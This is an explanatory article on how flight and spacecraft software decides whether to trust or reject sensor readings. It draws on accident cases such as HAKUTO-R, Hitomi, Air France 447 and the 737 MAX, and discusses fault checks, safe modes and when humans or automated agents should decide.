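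Engineers often start with simpler checks that don't need a Kalman filter. A *range check* rejects values outside fixed bounds. A *rate check* rejects a reading that differs too much from the previous one. A *cross-sensor check* tests whether readings of different quantities fit a known physical relation. For example, a change in altitude should equal vertical speed multiplied by time.

Suppose the lander is at 9 km and descending at 50 m per second. The range check allows altitudes from 0 to 100 km, and the rate check allows changes of up to 100 m per second. The cross-sensor check compares the altimeter's change over ten seconds with the change expected from the accelerometers, and allows a difference of up to 50 m.

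| What happens | Range check | Rate check | Cross-sensor check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter returns 999 km | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Altimeter sticks at 9 km | Misses it | Misses it | Rejects within ten seconds |
| Altimeter drifts by 1 m per second | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Ground really drops by 3 km | Accepts correctly | Rejects wrongly | Rejects wrongly |

The range check catches only absurd values, though it is the only check here that handles the crater correctly. The rate check is reliable only when the measured quantity cannot jump, which is true of the lander's altitude above a fixed level but not of its distance to the ground. It also depends on the previous reading being right. If a wrong value gets through, the return to the correct one looks like a second jump. The rate check does not detect a stuck sensor unless the designers also set a minimum change.

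A cross-sensor check can catch a stuck sensor but does not show which of the two sensors is wrong. It can still give evidence about a sudden jump. If the altimeter reading jumps up by 3 km but then keeps falling at 50 m per second, the altimeter is probably measuring real ground. A reading that freezes or scatters points to a fault. But a fault that adds a constant 3 km would look the same as a crater floor, and the agent would need a map, a camera or another altimeter to tell them apart.

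Some checks use the conditions of the measurement rather than its value. The handbook describes rejecting a radio signal that passes too low through the atmosphere or arrives from too close to the Sun's direction. Such a rule can reject a distorted signal even when its value looks plausible, and it needs only a rough position. But it covers only the causes of error that engineers know about.

All three simple checks in the table miss the slow drift, and the Kalman gate can miss it too. Suppose the altimeter in the lock-out example drifts by 1 m per cycle and the model is otherwise correct. The filter accepts each reading, and its estimate trails the readings by about 11 m. The residual stays far inside the 32 m gate while the altitude error grows without limit. An attacker who knows the gate can cause such a drift.

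## Which missions failed by rejecting true readings, and which by believing false ones?

Japan lost the Moon lander HAKUTO-R and the X-ray satellite Hitomi after their software rejected true readings. Software on Air France Flight 447 made the same mistake and silenced the stall warning, although the aircraft had already stalled for other reasons. The Mars lander Schiaparelli and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed because their software acted on false readings, and the Mars Polar Lander probably did too. Each craft had other data that pointed to the error, but no rule made its software use that data.

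### HAKUTO-R: a crater rim that looked like a broken sensor

The HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander began its descent from about 100 km above the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. It calculated its altitude from an inertial measurement unit, a set of gyroscopes and accelerometers, and checked the result with a laser rangefinder. According to SpaceNews, which covered the company's briefing, the two altitudes had converged by the time the lander approached Atlas Crater. When the lander crossed the rim, the ground below dropped by about 3 km.

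The rangefinder correctly showed the altitude jumping by that amount. The jump was larger than the software allowed for, so the software treated the rangefinder as broken and ignored its altitudes from then on. The rest of the descent went almost exactly to plan, except that the lander was too high. It had slowed to less than 1 m per second and was upright when it reached what its computer estimated to be the surface, about 5 km above the real one. It kept sinking at about 1 m per second. Reaching the ground at that speed would have taken more than 80 minutes, and the lander ran out of fuel long before then. SpaceNews puts the crash speed at more than 100 m per second, which fits a fall from 5 km in lunar gravity (about 127 m per second).

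The 3 km drop at the rim explains only part of the 5 km error, and ispace does not break the figure down. Once the software stopped using the rangefinder, nothing corrected the inertial estimate, so accumulated errors and further changes in the terrain could both have contributed.

The filter that rejected the rangefinder was deliberate. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company wanted to make the control system "more robust against a sensor hardware failure". That was sensible, since a lander that follows a broken rangefinder can crash. The filter also suited the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a basalt plain with few craters, where a sudden 3 km jump in the readings would almost certainly come from a fault. But a working rangefinder should show such a jump at the edge of a deep crater.

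ispace moved the landing site to Atlas Crater after the mission had passed its critical design review in February 2021. Ujiie said the aim was to get the most out of the mission for the company and its paying customers. The move made a true jump far more likely, but the rule for judging jumps stayed the same. The company ran numerous landing simulations before the flight, but later found that they had not adequately included the terrain along the new route. The American engineering company Draper had developed the software. ispace accepted the blame, because the fault lay in the requirements it had given Draper.

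A wider gate over the rim would have prevented the rejection, and a way to undo it might also have saved the lander. The rangefinder's later readings must have fallen steadily as the lander descended, which a broken sensor's probably would not have done. At the end, the lander's computer also had a simpler clue, because it estimated an altitude of zero but the lander had not touched down. A timer could have made the computer accept the rangefinder's readings again when no touchdown followed. By then, however, the lander may not have had enough fuel for another 5 km of controlled descent.

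### Hitomi: four minutes of drift

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched the Hitomi satellite on 17 February 2016 to study black holes and galaxy clusters. It broke up less than six weeks later. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) traces the loss to a chain of errors that began when the satellite's software rejected readings from an accurate sensor.

The satellite estimated its attitude, the direction it was pointing, from two instruments. Gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and the software added up these rates to track the attitude. Gyroscopes have a small bias, so they register a slow rotation even when a craft is still. A Kalman filter estimated this bias by comparing the gyroscope-based attitude with that from a star tracker, a camera that works out attitude from the positions of stars. The software then subtracted the bias.

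On 26 March, Hitomi turned towards a galaxy. As the turn was ending, the Earth began to block the star tracker's view. The tracker found its stars again at about 04:10 Japanese time, and the filter restarted. The designers had given the filter a high gain after each turn so that it would settle quickly and leave more time for observing, but this also made the bias estimate briefly shoot up. The same thing had happened on earlier turns without causing harm, because steady star tracker data soon brought the estimate down again.

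This time the tracker lost its stars almost at once, probably because its default settings left it too few bright ones to use. JAXA had planned to tune those settings in orbit after 26 March. The bias estimate stuck at 21.7° per hour, when the true bias was about 0.3°. The software subtracted the false bias from the gyroscope readings and calculated that the motionless satellite was turning. To counter this apparent rotation, it used the reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by changing speed. This set the satellite turning at about 21.7° per hour, while its estimated attitude stayed on target.

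By 04:14 the star tracker was working again, but the software used its own attitude estimate and ignored the tracker whenever the two differed by more than 1°. At 21.7° per hour, four minutes of drift comes to about 1.4°. The software would have accepted the tracker's readings only if the tracker had returned within 2 minutes and 46 seconds. The table gives JAXA's times and the gap between the two attitudes, calculated by assuming a constant drift from 04:10.

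| Time | Event | Gap between estimated and true attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 04:10 | The tracker finds its stars, the filter restarts, and the tracker soon drops out | about 0° |
| 04:13 | The gap reaches the limit | 1° |
| 04:14 | The tracker is working again, but the software rejects its data | 1.4° |
| 05:49 | A ground station receives data from the satellite | 36° |
| 07:31 | Second contact | 73° |
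| 09:52 | Third contact | 124° |

JAXA gives two reasons for the 1° rule. The star tracker sometimes produced stray bad values, and the gyroscopes were accurate enough to do without it for a while. Staff on the ground could handle any longer disagreement. Both reasons depend on a good bias estimate, but the rule included no check of the estimate. The tracker was normally accurate to 8.8 arcseconds, so a gap of 1.4° was nearly 600 times its usual error and could only come from a gross fault in the tracker or a mistake in the estimate. The tracker's true readings moved away from the estimate smoothly, at exactly the rate of the supposed gyroscope bias, whereas stray bad values would have been scattered.

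### From a slow turn to a break-up

Hitomi also carried a sun sensor, which could have exposed the error. The satellite was supposed to switch to safe mode if the Sun moved too far from its usual position, but the software calculated the Sun's position from its own attitude estimate, so the check could not detect an error in that estimate. The designers had decided against using the sensor because it measured angles reliably only within 20°, while the Sun could be up to 30° off during normal observations. They feared that using it would trigger needless safe modes and interrupt observations.

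They also considered but did not adopt two other triggers, one for when the Sun left the sensor's full 41° field of view and one for when the star tracker's data went unused for too long. They relied on ground staff to catch the second problem by watching a counter in the satellite's telemetry, but JAXA found that the instructions for doing so had not been communicated well enough. The satellite also had a second star tracker, but the team had not finished adjusting the trackers and was using only one.

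Ground stations received data from Hitomi three times after the turn began. The data showed a wrong attitude, low power from the solar panels and odd temperatures, but no command corrected the attitude estimate. The reaction wheels kept accumulating momentum. Electromagnets normally removed this momentum by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but they too relied on the attitude estimate and pushed in the wrong directions. By the last contact, the stored momentum was 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to the design limit of 120.

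When the satellite passed the limit, it switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. This mode could have saved the satellite, because it used backup gyroscopes and found the Sun with the sun sensor. But the thruster settings were wrong. The satellite had extended a long boom in February, which changed how its mass was distributed, so an operator at a support company had prepared new settings. The operator did not know that one software tool required negative numbers to be entered as positive ones. Nobody ran the planned simulation, and JAXA sent the settings to the satellite on 28 February without noticing that it had been skipped.

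The error did no harm for four weeks because the satellite did not need those settings. On 26 March, the thrusters sped the rotation up instead of stopping it. JAXA's analysis suggests that the solar panels would break off when the rotation reached about 150° per second, and it estimates that the break-up happened at about 10:37. JAXA gave up on recovering the satellite on 28 April.

The false rejection started this chain of events but probably would not have destroyed the satellite on its own. At 21.7° per hour, a full turn takes more than 16 hours, slow enough for a working safe mode to stop. The wrong thruster settings could have destroyed Hitomi the first time it entered safe mode for any reason. More broadly, JAXA criticized the project for setting detailed requirements for good observing conditions but few for safety. The 1° limit, the high gain and the unused sun sensor all reflect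 that preference.

### Air France 447: a stall warning that stopped during the stall

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), at 02:10:05 ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, though a separate stall warning still worked.

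The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute while losing speed. It stalled and began to fall. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it. At about 02:11:40 the captain returned from his rest. Within seconds, according to ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, all the recorded airspeeds had become invalid and the warning had stopped, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall.

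The stall warning depended on vanes that measure the angle of attack, and the aircraft's systems treated the vanes' readings as invalid whenever all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. This rule prevents false warnings on the ground, where a slow-moving aircraft has too little airflow to align the vanes. The rule makes much less sense in flight, where a measured speed below 60 knots means either that the airliner has stalled or that the speed is wrong, and neither is a good reason to switch off a stall warning.

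The vanes correctly indicated a stall. From about 02:12 the angle of attack averaged around 40°, and no valid reading fell below 35° for the rest of the flight. In normal cruise, the warning sounds at an angle only about 1.5° above the usual one. The warning came back whenever a measured speed rose above the limit. Lowering the nose, which is how pilots recover from a stall, could therefore bring the warning back, while slowing down further could silence it. The cockpit had no display of the angle of attack, so the pilots could not tell whether silence meant that the stall was over or that the system had discarded the data.

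This rejection did not cause the stall, and it came too late to explain why the two co-pilots failed to react. The BEA blames the false airspeeds, the pilots' inappropriate control inputs, and their failure to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed and to recognise the stall. The pilots may also have rejected a true reading, the stall warning. It had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected, which may have made it less believable. The flight director, which displays steering guidance, was showing a command to raise the nose. The pilot may also have feared flying too fast, and may have shared the common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall. Crews in earlier incidents with unreliable airspeeds had often doubted the stall warning.

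The silence probably confused the captain most, because he had not seen how the situation developed. The BEA concludes that the repeated starts and stops of the warning made it harder for him to work out what was wrong. It also judges that by 02:12 only an extremely determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The aircraft fell the last 31,500 feet in about two and a half minutes. The rule may therefore have deprived the crew of a last chance to identify the stall, but a continuous warning might well have changed nothing. According to Flying, the BEA recommended reviewing how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds.

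### Mars Polar Lander: a touchdown signal 63 seconds old

NASA never heard from its Mars Polar Lander again after it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the cause of the loss is not certain. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, nevertheless finds "little doubt" that the engines shut down too early.

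The lander was to unfold its three legs about 1,500 m above the ground. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and in tests the jolt of unfolding usually triggered it for about 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software checked the sensors every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown if any sensor was positive on two checks in a row. This test had to be short because the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of a real landing to keep the lander from tipping over. But a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always pass it. In two tests with a similar lander under Mars-like temperatures, at least one leg produced a signal that would have shut down the engines.

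The software was not supposed to use the touchdown signals until the radar measured an altitude of 40 m. It waited until then to act, but it never erased the signals it had recorded earlier. About 63 seconds after the legs unfolded, it would have found a stored touchdown signal and switched off the engines. JPL estimates that the lander was then descending at 13 m per second and hit the ground at 20 to 22 m per second.

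A health check at 40 m was meant to catch broken sensors by looking for any that were signaling touchdown at that moment, while the lander was still in the air. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed and the software accepted its stored reading. Engineers fixed this for the next lander by adding one line of code to reset the stored value. The radar had also just measured 40 m of empty space below the legs, but the software used this measurement only to decide when to start looking for a touchdown, not as evidence against one.

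Engineers had known from tests of the legs that the sensors could give false signals. The system requirements prohibited using the sensors' data before the final metres of the descent, but the software requirements omitted this rule. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible way to lose the mission, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them.

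### Schiaparelli: an altitude below the ground

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander opened its parachute 12 km above Mars on 19 October 2016 and began to swing faster than its gyroscopes could measure. Their output stuck at its maximum, a condition called saturation. Spaceflight Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* reports that the swinging was real, so the reading correctly indicated a very fast rotation. But the software wrongly treated the maximum as an exact and constant rate, although the lander was swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second.

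ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that the saturation lasted about one second. In that time, the estimated attitude went wrong by about 165°, so the computer calculated that the lander was nearly upside down when it was hanging normally under its parachute.

The radar altimeter then switched on and worked correctly. It measured distances along slanted beams, which the software converted into a height by multiplying them by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical. Because the attitude estimate was wrong, the cosine was negative, and so was the height. The inquiry's timeline, which West East Space reproduces, shows that the software detected a conflict between the radar and the inertial estimate. After more than five seconds of disagreement, it accepted the radar readings without checking the attitude estimate, because landing without the radar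 was impossible.

Because the lander's estimated altitude was below zero, the conditions for the final steps of the landing were already met. The lander dropped its parachute, fired its thrusters for three seconds instead of about 30, and fell from a height of 3.7 km, hitting the ground at about 150 m per second.

Schiaparelli lacked a simple plausibility check that could have rejected impossible estimates, such as the lander hanging upside down from its parachute or being below the ground. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* explains that the designers planned for radar faults but treated the inertial estimate as always free of errors. Their parachute models predicted much gentler motion, so they did not expect the inertial sensor to saturate. The inquiry found that other onboard measurements could have revealed the mistake,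 and that the lander was not yet lost when the attitude estimate went wrong.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor where there were two

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. On 29 October 2018, a false reading triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610. *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* (Keneally, 2019) reports that workers had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor the day before, leaving it with an undetected error of 21°. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading triggered MCAS. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, respectively (Albright, 2019).

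The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. The pilots' website Code7700 explains that the flight computer in control had access to the other side's data but was not allowed to use it. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, but detecting a disagreement would have been enough here. Many older aircraft have a system that pushes the nose down in a stall. Most of these systems compare two sensors and only alert the crew if they disagree. Not pushing the nose down is usually safe because real stalls are rare and the pilots can respond to one themselves.

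An alert that should have told the Lion Air pilots that the sensors disagreed was also not working, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, which made it harder for them to recognise what was moving the nose. MCAS's failure to compare the two sensors is therefore only part of the explanation, and the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors (summarised in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019)). World of Aviation reports that Boeing has since changed MCAS to compare both sensors.

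### Comparing the two kinds of mistake

The first three rows of the table are true readings that the software rejected, and the last three are false readings that it acted on.

| Case | What was surprising | Rule that decided | Other evidence on board | Was the decision reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAKUTO-R | Altitude jumped by 3 km | Ignore the rangefinder if it is too far from the estimate | Later rangefinder readings; no contact at "zero" altitude | In principle, while fuel lasted, but the software had no rule for it |
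| Hitomi | Star tracker differed from the estimate by over 1° | Use the estimate | Sun sensor, second star tracker, falling solar power | Yes, for almost six hours, by command from the ground |
| Air France 447 | Measured airspeed below 60 knots in flight | Treat the angle of attack as invalid | Rapid loss of altitude | Yes, the warning returned when the measured speed rose |
| Mars Polar Lander (probable) | Touchdown signal at 1,500 m | Stop the engines if any leg has recorded a touchdown | Radar altitude of 40 m | No |
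| Schiaparelli | Rotation beyond the gyroscopes' range | Treat the maximum as the true rate | Impossible attitude and altitude | Yes, until it dropped the parachute |
| 737 MAX | High angle of attack | Trust one sensor | The sensor on the other side | Yes, by pilots who recognised the problem in time |

The rejections on HAKUTO-R and Hitomi did no immediate damage. Both spacecraft kept working while evidence against the rejection accumulated, so a rule that reconsidered the rejected sensor could have helped. The two Mars landers had far less time. Better information was useless once the software had stopped the engines or dropped the parachute, so the check had to come before the action. The 737 MAX is an exception because the pilots could still have stopped MCAS after it acted on a false reading.

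Schiaparelli also shows that accepting a sensor's readings again after rejecting them is not enough. Like Hitomi, it had a badly wrong attitude estimate that came from its gyroscopes, and another sensor that was working properly. Hitomi's software permanently ignored its star tracker, which would have corrected the estimate because it measures attitude. Schiaparelli's software accepted its radar after a few seconds, but the radar could not correct the estimate because the software used the wrong attitude to interpret the readings. Both craft were destroyed. When a sensor and an estimate keep disagreeing, the software therefore has to test the estimate as well as the sensor.

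The two groups also overlap more than the table suggests, because accepting one false reading can make every later true reading look wrong. Hitomi's software rejected a true attitude reading only because it was relying on a false bias estimate. On the Airbus whose angle-of-attack sensors froze near Pamplona, the computers accepted two false readings and therefore rejected the true one.

### What accident records leave out

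A list like this cannot show which mistake is more common, or whether a given check does more good than harm. When a check correctly rejects a bad reading, the flight continues and there is no accident to investigate, so its successes rarely appear in the public record. Each failure, however, may get a report of several hundred pages.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 landers use a filter like HAKUTO-R's. On 40 of them the rangefinder fails and sends wrong altitudes, and another five cross a crater rim that the software does not expect. Suppose also that believing a false reading or rejecting a true one always destroys the lander. The filter saves the 40 and loses the five. Without it, engineers would have lost 40 landers instead of five. But the accident record contains five false rejections and no false acceptances, so engineers who relied on it alone could conclude that they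 should remove the filter.

Larger collections of accidents have the same limitation. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) summarises 55 serious software failures in aerospace. In 85% of them the software produced wrong output, and in the rest it stopped producing output. In 40% the cause was missing code, such as code for a requirement nobody had written down or for a situation the software could not handle. These figures can help engineers decide which failures to prepare for. But the collection includes only cases that led to death, injury, the loss of a mission or a close call, so it does not show how often software handled a strange reading correctly.

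Investigators sometimes bring together some records of earlier, harmless sensor failures only after an accident. After Hitomi was lost, JAXA searched the satellite's earlier data and found 19 occasions on which a star tracker had stopped tracking or marked its own data as invalid. The BEA likewise studied earlier flights on which A330s and A340s had lost reliable airspeed while cruising.

The record also over-represents craft that kept transmitting. HAKUTO-R sent data until it hit the Moon, so ispace could identify the rejected readings within a month. The Mars Polar Lander sent nothing during its descent, so the review board had to infer the cause from the code and ground tests. Other craft that vanished without sending data may have made either mistake, but they can't be counted under either one.

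To compare the two error rates, operators would have to record every reading their software accepts or rejects on ordinary flights, then work out which decisions were right. NASA's account of the successful first Orion flight, whose filter rejected no measurements, is a small example of such a record.

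## What should an agent do when it cannot tell?

An agent that cannot tell whether a reading is true should usually put off any action it cannot undo and use the time to find out more. How long it can wait depends on what NASA calls the *time to criticality*, the time between a fault and when its effects irrevocably compromise the mission. This may be months for a slow propellant leak on a planetary probe but only seconds for a wrong altitude during a landing.

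### Ways to postpone the decision

In the earlier example of the invented lander, the altimeter reads 12 km while the computer estimates 9 km. If the computer averaged the two, its answer of 10.5 km would be wrong by 1.5 km whichever figure is right. Giving a reading less weight suits a sensor that has become noisier, but it works badly for one that is either right or broken.

The computer could instead run two estimates, one that accepts the altimeter and one that ignores it, and check which better predicts the other sensors' readings. Each further doubt of this kind doubles the number of estimates, so ten doubts would produce 1,024, and the software has to drop the unlikely ones to limit the computing power it needs. Meanwhile, the lander must follow a single path. Braking for the lower altitude protects it from an early crash but burns extra fuel if the ground is really 12 km down, which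 is how HAKUTO-R was lost.

A different kind of sensor may show whether a reading is correct. NASA's handbook gives the example of voltage, current and resistance, where any two measurements predict the third. The extra sensor adds mass, uses power and can itself fail.

The lander can also act in a way that tests the altimeter, which control engineers call *active fault diagnosis*. Suppose it tilts by 20° over level ground. Its laser beam now reaches the ground at a slant and travels about 6.4% further. Ignoring the descent during the manoeuvre, the altimeter would read:

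| What is true | Before the tilt | After the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| The ground is 12 km below | 12.00 km | 12.77 km |
| The ground is 9 km below and the altimeter adds 3 km | 12.00 km | 12.58 km |
| The altimeter is stuck | 12.00 km | 12.00 km |

The lander can tell a constant 3 km altimeter error from a real drop by tilting, but not by watching the readings fall. However, the slanted beam hits the ground about 4 km to the side, so the result is misleading if the terrain there is a couple of hundred metres higher or lower, as it may well be near a crater. Tilting also points the engine the wrong way. Tests like this are least disruptive early on, before the agent needs the answer. A software agent can run one by giving a tool it doubts a problem whose answer it already knows.

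### Letting a rejected sensor back in

Software can stop using a rejected sensor's readings but keep checking them, and start using them again once they have passed the check for long enough. A bad check can keep out a working sensor. Hitomi's software compared its star tracker with an estimate that was wrong and getting worse, so the tracker could never pass. For the lander's altimeter, a better check is whether its readings fall as fast as the lander is descending, since that does not depend on the disputed altitude.

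A fixed waiting period before a sensor is trusted again works badly for faults that come and go. On Qantas Flight 72, the computers began using a unit's readings again after 1.2 seconds without checking that they were back to normal, and accepted a second spike. Designers can instead require a longer run of normal readings after each fault, for example 5 seconds, then 10, then 20. A sensor that spiked every eight seconds would then be readmitted after its first spike but not after later ones.

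A time limit on rejecting a sensor's readings helps when a good sensor keeps failing its checks because the estimate is wrong. The limit should depend on how quickly the estimate gets worse without the sensor. If the altitude error can grow by 10 m per second and the landing can tolerate an error of 300 m, the limit is 30 seconds. When the time is up, the software should test the estimate as well as the sensor, which Schiaparelli's software failed to do.

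### Safe mode, and when stopping is dangerous

A spacecraft coasting through space can often stop its work and signal for help. In safe mode, it switches off nonessential equipment but keeps the functions it needs to survive, such as pointing its solar panels at the Sun. It must still accept commands and send data so that engineers on the ground can find the fault. NASA recommends safe mode as the default response to any failure in free flight for which designers have no specific remedy prepared.

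The great advantage of safe mode is that the craft can enter it without diagnosing the fault. The craft usually loses observing time as a result. Safe mode also has to work the first time it is needed, and Hitomi's did not because its thruster settings were wrong.

A spacecraft can have several degrees of safe mode. Jones, Fretz and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems*, describe the Parker Solar Probe, which is out of contact with Earth during many of its passes near the Sun. If the probe can trace a fault to one subsystem, it stays in its operational mode, which has three levels that depend partly on battery charge and attitude control. Any of nine more serious conditions sends it into one of three safe modes. Overheating or a low battery triggers a mode that deals with power and temperature, a processor problem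 triggers a standby mode, and a long silence from Earth triggers a mode that tries to restore contact. Close to the Sun, the probe has to keep its heat shield facing the Sun even in safe mode, so it cannot switch everything off.

Safe mode works in free flight, where most faults take a long time to do harm, but not during a landing, because a lander that stops braking to wait for instructions will fall. NASA puts the time a fault takes to become critical during entry, descent and landing at milliseconds to seconds. Some engine burns can't wait either. If a rocket leaves a spacecraft in a low, unstable orbit, the craft must raise that orbit soon or it will fall out of orbit.

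The handbook therefore suggests that major missions should *fail safe* outside critical events and *fail operational* during them. Failing operational means continuing the task despite the fault. This costs more because the craft needs highly reliable parts or spares that can take over at once, and software that switches to the spares without help.

Designers can sometimes prepare a safe way out of a dangerous phase. A spacecraft that develops a fault while docking can back away to a holding point and try again later. A crewed rocket can abort, meaning the capsule escapes from the rocket and brings the crew home. But an abort cannot be undone, so a false alarm ends a mission that could have continued.

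### How often would a rocket abort by mistake?

In *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, Melcher, Cruz and colleagues developed a way to estimate how likely an abort trigger on NASA's Space Launch System is to raise a false alarm or miss a real emergency. An *abort trigger* is the set of sensors, electronics, computers and software that detects one kind of emergency. In their worked example, which uses partly fictitious failure rates, the trigger detects low pressure in a propellant tank. Four sensors normally read 40 pounds per square inch (psi). Each of three flight computers averages the four readings and recommends an abort if the average stays below 25 psi for a set time.

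The software can first *qualify* the data by discarding readings close to zero or to the sensor's maximum of 60 psi, since these probably come from a broken sensor. The effect is large when sensors fail at these extremes:

| True pressure | Failed sensors | Average without the check | Average with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 psi | One reads 0 | 30 psi (no abort) | 40 psi (no abort) |
| 40 psi | Two read 0 | 20 psi (false abort) | 40 psi (no abort) |
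| 20 psi | One reads 60 | 30 psi (missed abort) | 20 psi (abort) |

To bound the chances of a false abort and a missed one, the engineers list the known ways each part can fail and how often each happens. Failures that leave a reading somewhere between zero and the maximum are the hardest to assess, because their effect depends on the exact value. Melcher and colleagues therefore assume the worst, treating all these failures as readings of zero when they calculate the chance of a false abort, and as maximum readings when they calculate the chance of a missed one. They then combine the figures for a ten-minute flight using a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that lead to a given result, and allow for failures that share a cause.

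In the example, the check lowered the chance of a false abort from 5.7 to 5.1 in ten million flights, and the chance of missing a real emergency from 3.7 to 3.3 in ten million. Both fell by only about 10% because most of the risk came from flight computers failing together, which a check on the sensors cannot prevent. The check can also fail, and this cancelled between a fifth and a third of its benefit.

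These totals understate the risk. The fault tree counts the sensors as failed only if at least three of the four fail, but a single sensor stuck at the maximum can hide an emergency if the pressure is only a little below the limit. At the example's failure rates, the chance of that on one flight is about 21 in a million, more than 50 times the calculated chance of a missed abort. The check would also miss many in-between failures, such as two sensors stuck at 8 psi, which would pull the average down to 24 psi and cause a false abort. The 10% gain is therefore unreliable, but the bounding method is still useful because engineers can skip a much longer simulation if a correct worst-case total meets the requirements.

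### Two sensors and a switch on STS-51-F

An in-between failure of this kind shut down an engine of the space shuttle Challenger on 29 July 1985, during mission STS-51-F. Each of the shuttle's three main engines had two sensors that measured the temperature at a fuel pump. If the temperature passed a limit called the redline, the engine's computer shut it down before it could explode. The computer ignored readings above a second, higher limit because only a broken sensor would produce them.

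NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) gives the times of the sensor failures, and NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) describes what the flight controllers did:

| Time after lift-off | What happened | Automatic shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 min 41 s | One of engine 1's sensors fails, and the computer ignores it | On |
| 5 min 43 s | The other sensor drifts past the redline, and engine 1 shuts down | Switches off by itself for engines 2 and 3 |
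| About 7 min | Challenger can now reach Europe on one engine | Flight controllers have it switched back on |
| 8 min 13 s | A sensor on engine 3 passes the redline | Flight controllers have it switched off again |
| 9 min 42 s | Engines 2 and 3 shut down at the end of the climb | |

Engine 1 was almost certainly healthy. The faulty reading was above the redline but not high enough for the engine's computer to reject it. If the pump had been hot, an oxidiser valve should have moved, and it had not. The pump's discharge pressure was also normal. The computer monitored that pressure too, but shut the engine down anyway.

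Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the engines, called for the shutdown limits to be inhibited. A few seconds before engine 3's sensor failed, Challenger had passed the point where it could lose another engine and still drop its external fuel tank safely. It now needed both engines to reach orbit. The limits had been worth having a minute earlier, when a second shutdown would have meant a landing in Europe. Howard had evidence that the sensors were failing, but a false alarm had also become much more dangerous, so a real fault had to be more probable than before to justify a shutdown.

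Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned, raised it later, and stayed in space a day longer than scheduled. Howard may not have saved the shuttle, because Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, warned that nobody could know whether engine 3 would have shut down without Howard's intervention. According to the mission report, that engine's other sensor stayed within limits. Inhibiting the limits was also risky, because an engine that really was overheating could then have exploded. Human oversight had not prevented engine 1 from shutting down, although that engine had depended on a single drifting sensor for two minutes.

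### Who should have the final say?

The case for letting a person decide is that people can use information the designers never gave the software. Howard knew that the same type of sensor had just failed on another engine, and that if Challenger now lost a second engine, it could not drop its fuel tank safely. People can also recognise situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

The main argument against leaving the decision to people is delay. A deep-space probe may store its data for hours or days before its next contact with Earth. The signal then has to reach Earth, and engineers have to understand the problem, agree on a response and wait for a chance to send it. Even for aircraft, NASA suggests leaving a fault to operators on the ground only if it takes more than 30 to 60 seconds to become critical. The shuttle's engine computers took a reading every second and acted after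 only three bad ones in a row. People can hardly veto a decision made that quickly, but they can decide beforehand whether to allow it, as the flight controllers did with the shutdown limits.

People also misjudge readings, so asking a person can lead an agent to do the wrong thing. NASA warns that a crew may call off a docking because of a harmless fault they do not understand. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car, which had been right to stop, drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

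Frequent requests make such mistakes more likely. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 requests for confirmation, and the right answer is "yes" to all but five. If the operator is tired and always answers "yes", they will be right 99.5% of the time but catch none of the five errors. Supervisors cannot detect this *alarm fatigue* from the operator's overall accuracy. They can look for it by mixing in test cases with known answers, but this gives the operator more work. Designers can also reduce the number of requests, but then the agent will settle more doubtful cases alone.

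People should therefore make the decision when they have time and know something the agent does not, and the agent should make it when waiting is more dangerous than a mistake. The agent also always needs a plan for when nobody answers.

### When 1,500 cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may sometimes ask a person to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up.

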